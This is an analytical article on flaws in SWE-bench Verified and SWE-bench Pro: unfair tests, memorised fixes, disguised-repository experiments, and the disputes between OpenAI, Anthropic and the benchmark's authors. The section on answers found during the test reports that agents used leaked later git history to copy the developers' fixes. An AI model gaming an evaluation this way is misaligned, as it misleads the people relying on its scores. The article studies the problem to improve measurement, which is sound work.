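Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, built SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects, written in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each task comes with human-written requirements and descriptions of any new interfaces, which should have removed much of the guesswork. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, when it stopped reporting Verified scores.

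Five months later OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. It based this decision on an audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of them as broken. Software engineers, five per task, put the number at 249, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a participant who had audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. They had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

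Scale AI published a revised version in October 2026. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and retired another 89. They sorted these 480 tasks by main defect.

| Main defect | Repaired | Retired | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | 119 | 22 | Correct work fails |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct work fails |
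| Faulty grading setup or environment | 228 | 19 | Correct work fails |
| Instructions give away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 | Task becomes too easy |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Incomplete work passes |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

In 223 cases the only task-specific repair was to the grading files, for example to run just the relevant tests instead of the whole suite. The repairs therefore don't show that two thirds of the original tasks were unfair. The first two rows, which are closer to what the earlier audits looked for, add up to 156 tasks, or 21%. That is within the range given on LessWrong and below OpenAI's estimate.

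If the instructions left out something that the tests check, Dan and colleagues had an engineer add it, and they never changed a test to match the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then wrote a solution from the revised instructions alone. The team kept the repair only if this solution passed the tests.

One repaired task, from the security scanner vuls, involves listing the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions said to use the folder's name if the scanner couldn't read an application's name, so AI systems returned `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. Once the instructions mentioned removing the `.app` ending, all five systems tested on the task solved it, though none had before. No tested system had previously solved 18 of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, and all the leading systems now solve 15. These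 results are more direct evidence of faulty instructions than a reviewer's opinion, because the hidden tests stayed the same and only the instructions changed.

Weak tests were harder to repair. When Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, they could strengthen the tests for about the same share as in Verified, so the harder tasks did not have more thorough tests. Dan and colleagues chose not to write new tests and retired all but one of the 34 tasks whose main defect was a test that missed part of the change. One of these tasks, from the software project flipt, was to add a cache, which stores data for reuse. Its tests checked only how the cache handles errors, so a version that never stored anything would have passed.

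## Do high scores reflect skill, or answers already seen?

Even if every test graded patches correctly, a system could pass without working out the fix. SWE-bench tasks are problems that developers of public code have already solved, and most of the solutions were online before companies trained the current models. A model may reproduce the fix from its training data. It may also have seen so much of the project in training that it quickly finds the right file, as an experienced Django developer would. And if the test environment doesn't block access to the answer, the model may look it up during the test. Reproducing or looking up the fix makes a score misleading. Familiarity with a project is real knowledge, but it won't help with a company's private code.

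### Naming the buggy file from the issue alone

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed to change. The models saw no code and no list of files.

| Tasks | Correct file named |
|---|---|
| 500 Verified tasks | 60–76% |
| 200 other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% |
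| 217 mostly newer issues from the same projects | 50–68% |
| 245 issues from seven other popular Python projects | up to 53% |

Liang and colleagues attribute the decline within the SWE-bench projects to memory of particular tasks. But OpenAI's annotators had selected the Verified tasks for clear issues, which make the file easier to guess. The lower scores on outside projects such as NumPy and pandas suggest familiarity with the 12 SWE-bench projects, though some projects may also name their files more predictably than others. The pattern held when the researchers excluded issues that mention a file path or an import statement.

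Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* Given only the issue, the models named at least one correct file in 71% to 73% of the Verified tasks, but in only 35% to 39% of tasks from the January 2025 edition of SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new GitHub issues. When the researchers also supplied a list of the project's files, this gap disappeared, and the gap between Verified and the September 2025 edition shrank from about 40 points to about 11.

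So the models' knowledge of the Verified projects was largely about where things are. In the real test, an agent can list the files itself, which removes much of this advantage.

### Fixes written from memory

In another experiment, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences (a token is a word or part of one) in the answer matched the developers' code. The highest share was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on outside projects. General familiarity with the projects can't easily explain why the share was so much lower on the newer issues. But a fix often leaves much of a function unchanged, so the models may have remembered old published code rather than the fix.

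In 2026, OpenAI tested more directly whether models could recall the fixes. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had the gold patch and the tests, so a separate judge model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI published one strong example of recall for each model.

The Gemini example is the most convincing. Given only the identifier django-11099, Gemini described the issue and reproduced the fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in the pattern for valid usernames so that a name can't end in a line break.

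The other two examples are weaker than OpenAI suggests. Given part of the issue for django-11451, GPT-5.2 recalled the new condition, `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model put the check before Django looks for the username under other names, so the patch would reject a login in which the program passes an email address instead of a username. Claude quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, but the comment belonged to old code that the fix deleted, so Claude could have learned it from Astropy's source without seeing the fix.

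The probe shows that models from all three companies had seen material from some of the tasks. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected or report scores without them, so readers can't tell from the probe how much this inflates scores.

The benchmark's own team compared leaderboard submissions with the gold patches, ignoring comments, which gives a rough idea of how much word-for-word copying takes place (SWE-bench, 2025). On average, submissions reproduced the gold patch exactly in 6.7% of Verified tasks, or about 34, and the highest share was 13%. One submission, Honeycomb, first appeared to match 78.7%, but its file contained 2,236 patches, most for tasks outside Verified. Of the 500 patches for Verified tasks, 16 matched.

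Exact copying can therefore explain at most about seven points of an average score. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, since many fixes are only a few lines long. But a model can reproduce a memorized fix in different code, which this check would miss.

### Disguising the projects

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) first tested what models remember by showing them each Verified issue piece by piece, without any code. For every model, human reviewers saw signs of leakage in more than 65% of tasks, and in more than 18% the model recalled specific lines of the patch or details of the tests. The reviewers didn't repeat this with newer tasks, so some of the apparent recall may be good guessing.

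The researchers then disguised the projects and measured how scores changed. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the code around the bug without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation layer converted the agent's commands back to the original names so the usual tests could grade the result. For the reordered and rewritten code, the team confirmed that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

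| Model and tasks | Original | Disguised | Increase in actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 Verified tasks | 56.7% | 42.3% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 newer tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% | 8% |

The largest drop, 14.4 points, was on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Scores for the three models tested on all of Verified fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points.

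Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most two. In the two models whose actions the team broke down, over 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the code. In django-11999, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 but produced the same patch. The models seem to have relied more on familiarity with the codebase than on memorised answers.

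Renaming could also lower scores for reasons unrelated to memory. "Ledger" is a misleading name for code that queries a database, and it might confuse a human programmer too. Renaming may also make narrow tests harder to pass, because an agent that follows the new naming style is less likely to choose the function name a hidden test expects.

Chen and colleagues tried to rule out such effects with 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model's score stayed at 17.27%, or 19 tasks, with the disguise. On Verified, the same model had solved 24% fewer tasks when they were disguised. An equal drop here would be only four or five tasks, which a few lucky passes could hide. The newer tasks were also much harder for the model, so the 19 it solved may be ones where the bug is easy to find under any name.

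The effort figures are better evidence, because they use all 110 tasks. The disguise increased the amount of text the model read by 22% on the newer tasks, compared with 255% on Verified. So the disguise probably isn't very confusing in itself, and prior knowledge does help on Verified. But the control tested only one model, and it can't separate recall of the fixes from familiarity with the projects.

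The size of the drop may not apply to models that do more work on each task. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran GPT-5.4-mini with the same scaffold and measured 73.0% on Verified, compared with 46.8% for Chen and colleagues. Its runs used about 1.8 million tokens per task, while their undisguised runs used fewer than 70,000. A model that explores so little has to rely more on what it learned in training. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which took more than twice as many actions as either GPT model in the undisguised runs, lost the fewest points.

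### Replies on memorisation

Jimenez and colleagues checked for memorisation in the 2023 paper that introduced SWE-bench. Most models scored about the same on tasks from before 2023 as on later ones. The result was reassuring about those models, but they solved so few tasks that a modest effect would have been hard to see. The comparison can't be repeated with current models, because every SWE-bench task predates their training cutoffs.

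In a June post on X, Press (2026) rejected the claim that SWE-bench is invalid because models trained on the answers, pointing out that scores are close to zero when such benchmarks first appear. The best SWE-bench score in 2023 was 1.96%, even though the fixes were already public. This is good evidence that having a fix somewhere in the training data isn't enough for a model to reproduce it.

Later models may remember more of SWE-bench Verified. When Liang and colleagues showed models the code just before a fix and asked them to continue it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 12.1% of the Verified tasks, and Claude 4 Opus did so in 31.6%. Greater skill could explain part of that increase, but as the benchmark became better known, its tasks and solutions also had more chances to enter training data.

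Anthropic tested whether memorisation explained the gains of Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9% on Verified in April 2026, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Another Claude model compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the model had produced it from memory. Anthropic told the comparing model to ignore similarities that any competent solution would have. Anthropic also checked for copied comments. If either check flagged any attempt at a task by any model, Anthropic removed that task for all the models.

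At Anthropic's main setting, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in Verified, Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points on any of the three benchmarks, so at least 9.6 of the original 13.1 points remained on Verified. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement, and says the model made similar gains on internal benchmarks that were never in its training data.

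This is good evidence on whether the new model is better than the old one, but weaker evidence on whether 93.9% is a fair score, since both models could benefit from memorisation that leaves no visible trace in the patch. Anthropic also acknowledges some signs of memorisation. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the developers' version and reproduced its helper functions exactly. The results also suggest it had memorised some of the harder tasks that the older models failed.

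### Answers found during the test

An agent that hasn't memorized a fix may still be able to look it up. SWE-bench gives agents a copy of the project and its history, the developers' record of earlier versions, which should end before the fix. In 2025 outsiders discovered that some later history was still accessible and that some agents had used it to find the developers' solution. One agent working on the testing tool pytest wrote that later versions had already fixed the bug and that it should apply the same fix.

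Members of the SWE-bench team replied on Hacker News. One called the gap "a classic bug" and said the team had written code to hide the later history and wrongly believed it was enough. Another said only recent models seemed to exploit the gap, which was why the team had missed it despite reading many records of agents' work. The team released corrected test environments.

A team member also said that only "a tiny fraction" of agents had used the gap, and only in very few of their runs. A reader objected that the team, by its own notes, had done only "a quick preliminary search" and had no automatic way to check past runs, but still thought the effect was probably small. The team's comparison of submissions with the gold patches supports this, because an agent that copied the fix would often match it exactly, and no valid submission did so on more than 13% of Verified.

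The risk that agents will look up the answers grows as they become more resourceful. Naman Jain of the coding-software company Cursor reports that sealing the repository's history and restricting internet access lowered one model's score on SWE-bench Pro from 87.1% to 73.0%. Epoch AI removes all later history and blocks network access when it runs SWE-bench Verified.

### Scores above the apparent ceiling

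The 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit found flawed offer another way to look for undeserved passes. If none can be passed fairly, the highest fair score on Verified is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. In Vals AI's September 2026 results, 16 models scored higher. The leader, Claude Opus 5, passed 485 tasks (97.00%), so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Even if only 5% to 10% of Verified is flawed, as Brand and Denain estimated, it passed at least 10 flawed tasks at the low end of that range and at least 35 at the high end.

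GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and memory probably explains some of these passes. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a new parameter called `edit_only` that isn't requested in the issue. The model wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter may have been added to Django "around 4.1 or 4.2". A developer working on the issue at the time could not have had this knowledge of Django's later development, though it doesn't necessarily include the fix itself.

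Good guesses may explain other passes. In pylint-4551, a programmer could guess the required name `get_annotation` from `get_visibility`, a function used in the same test file. But the audit found narrow tests in 49 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in total, so it passed at least 34 of the 49. It is unlikely to have guessed that many arbitrary details from naming style alone.

Some of the flaws may also be less serious than the ceiling implies. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", which leaves open that a model could pass some of them fairly. Even o3 may have solved some in a few of its runs. A thorough model might also pass a wide test by doing more than the task asks, such as adding support for non-prime numbers in sympy-18199.

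Agents could also have looked up answers, since Vals AI describes its test environments as isolated but doesn't say whether agents could reach the internet. The high scores most likely have a mixture of causes, and knowledge of the fixes or of later versions probably explains how agents passed many of the narrow tests. Having skilled programmers attempt the 82 tasks without that knowledge would show how many can be passed fairly.

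### OpenAI's withdrawal and Press's answer

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI argued that gains no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world ability and increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Its evidence of unfair tests and exposure was good reason to distrust small differences between leading models. But the evidence didn't establish the broader claim about why scores were rising, and Anthropic's filtered results two months later count against that claim.

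Press responded on Hacker News in April. He agreed that Verified was saturated, at 93.9%, but said that anyone who hadn't reached that number "still has more room for growth". Vals AI's results fit this description. The top seven models are within two points (ten tasks) of each other, while smaller models such as Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, at 52.8%, are far behind. Vals AI no longer runs Verified on new models because scores have saturated.

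One reader replied that Press had missed OpenAI's point that some tests are wrong and models have memorised some of the answers. Room for growth doesn't settle that objection, because a weaker system can also gain points by having seen more of the answers.
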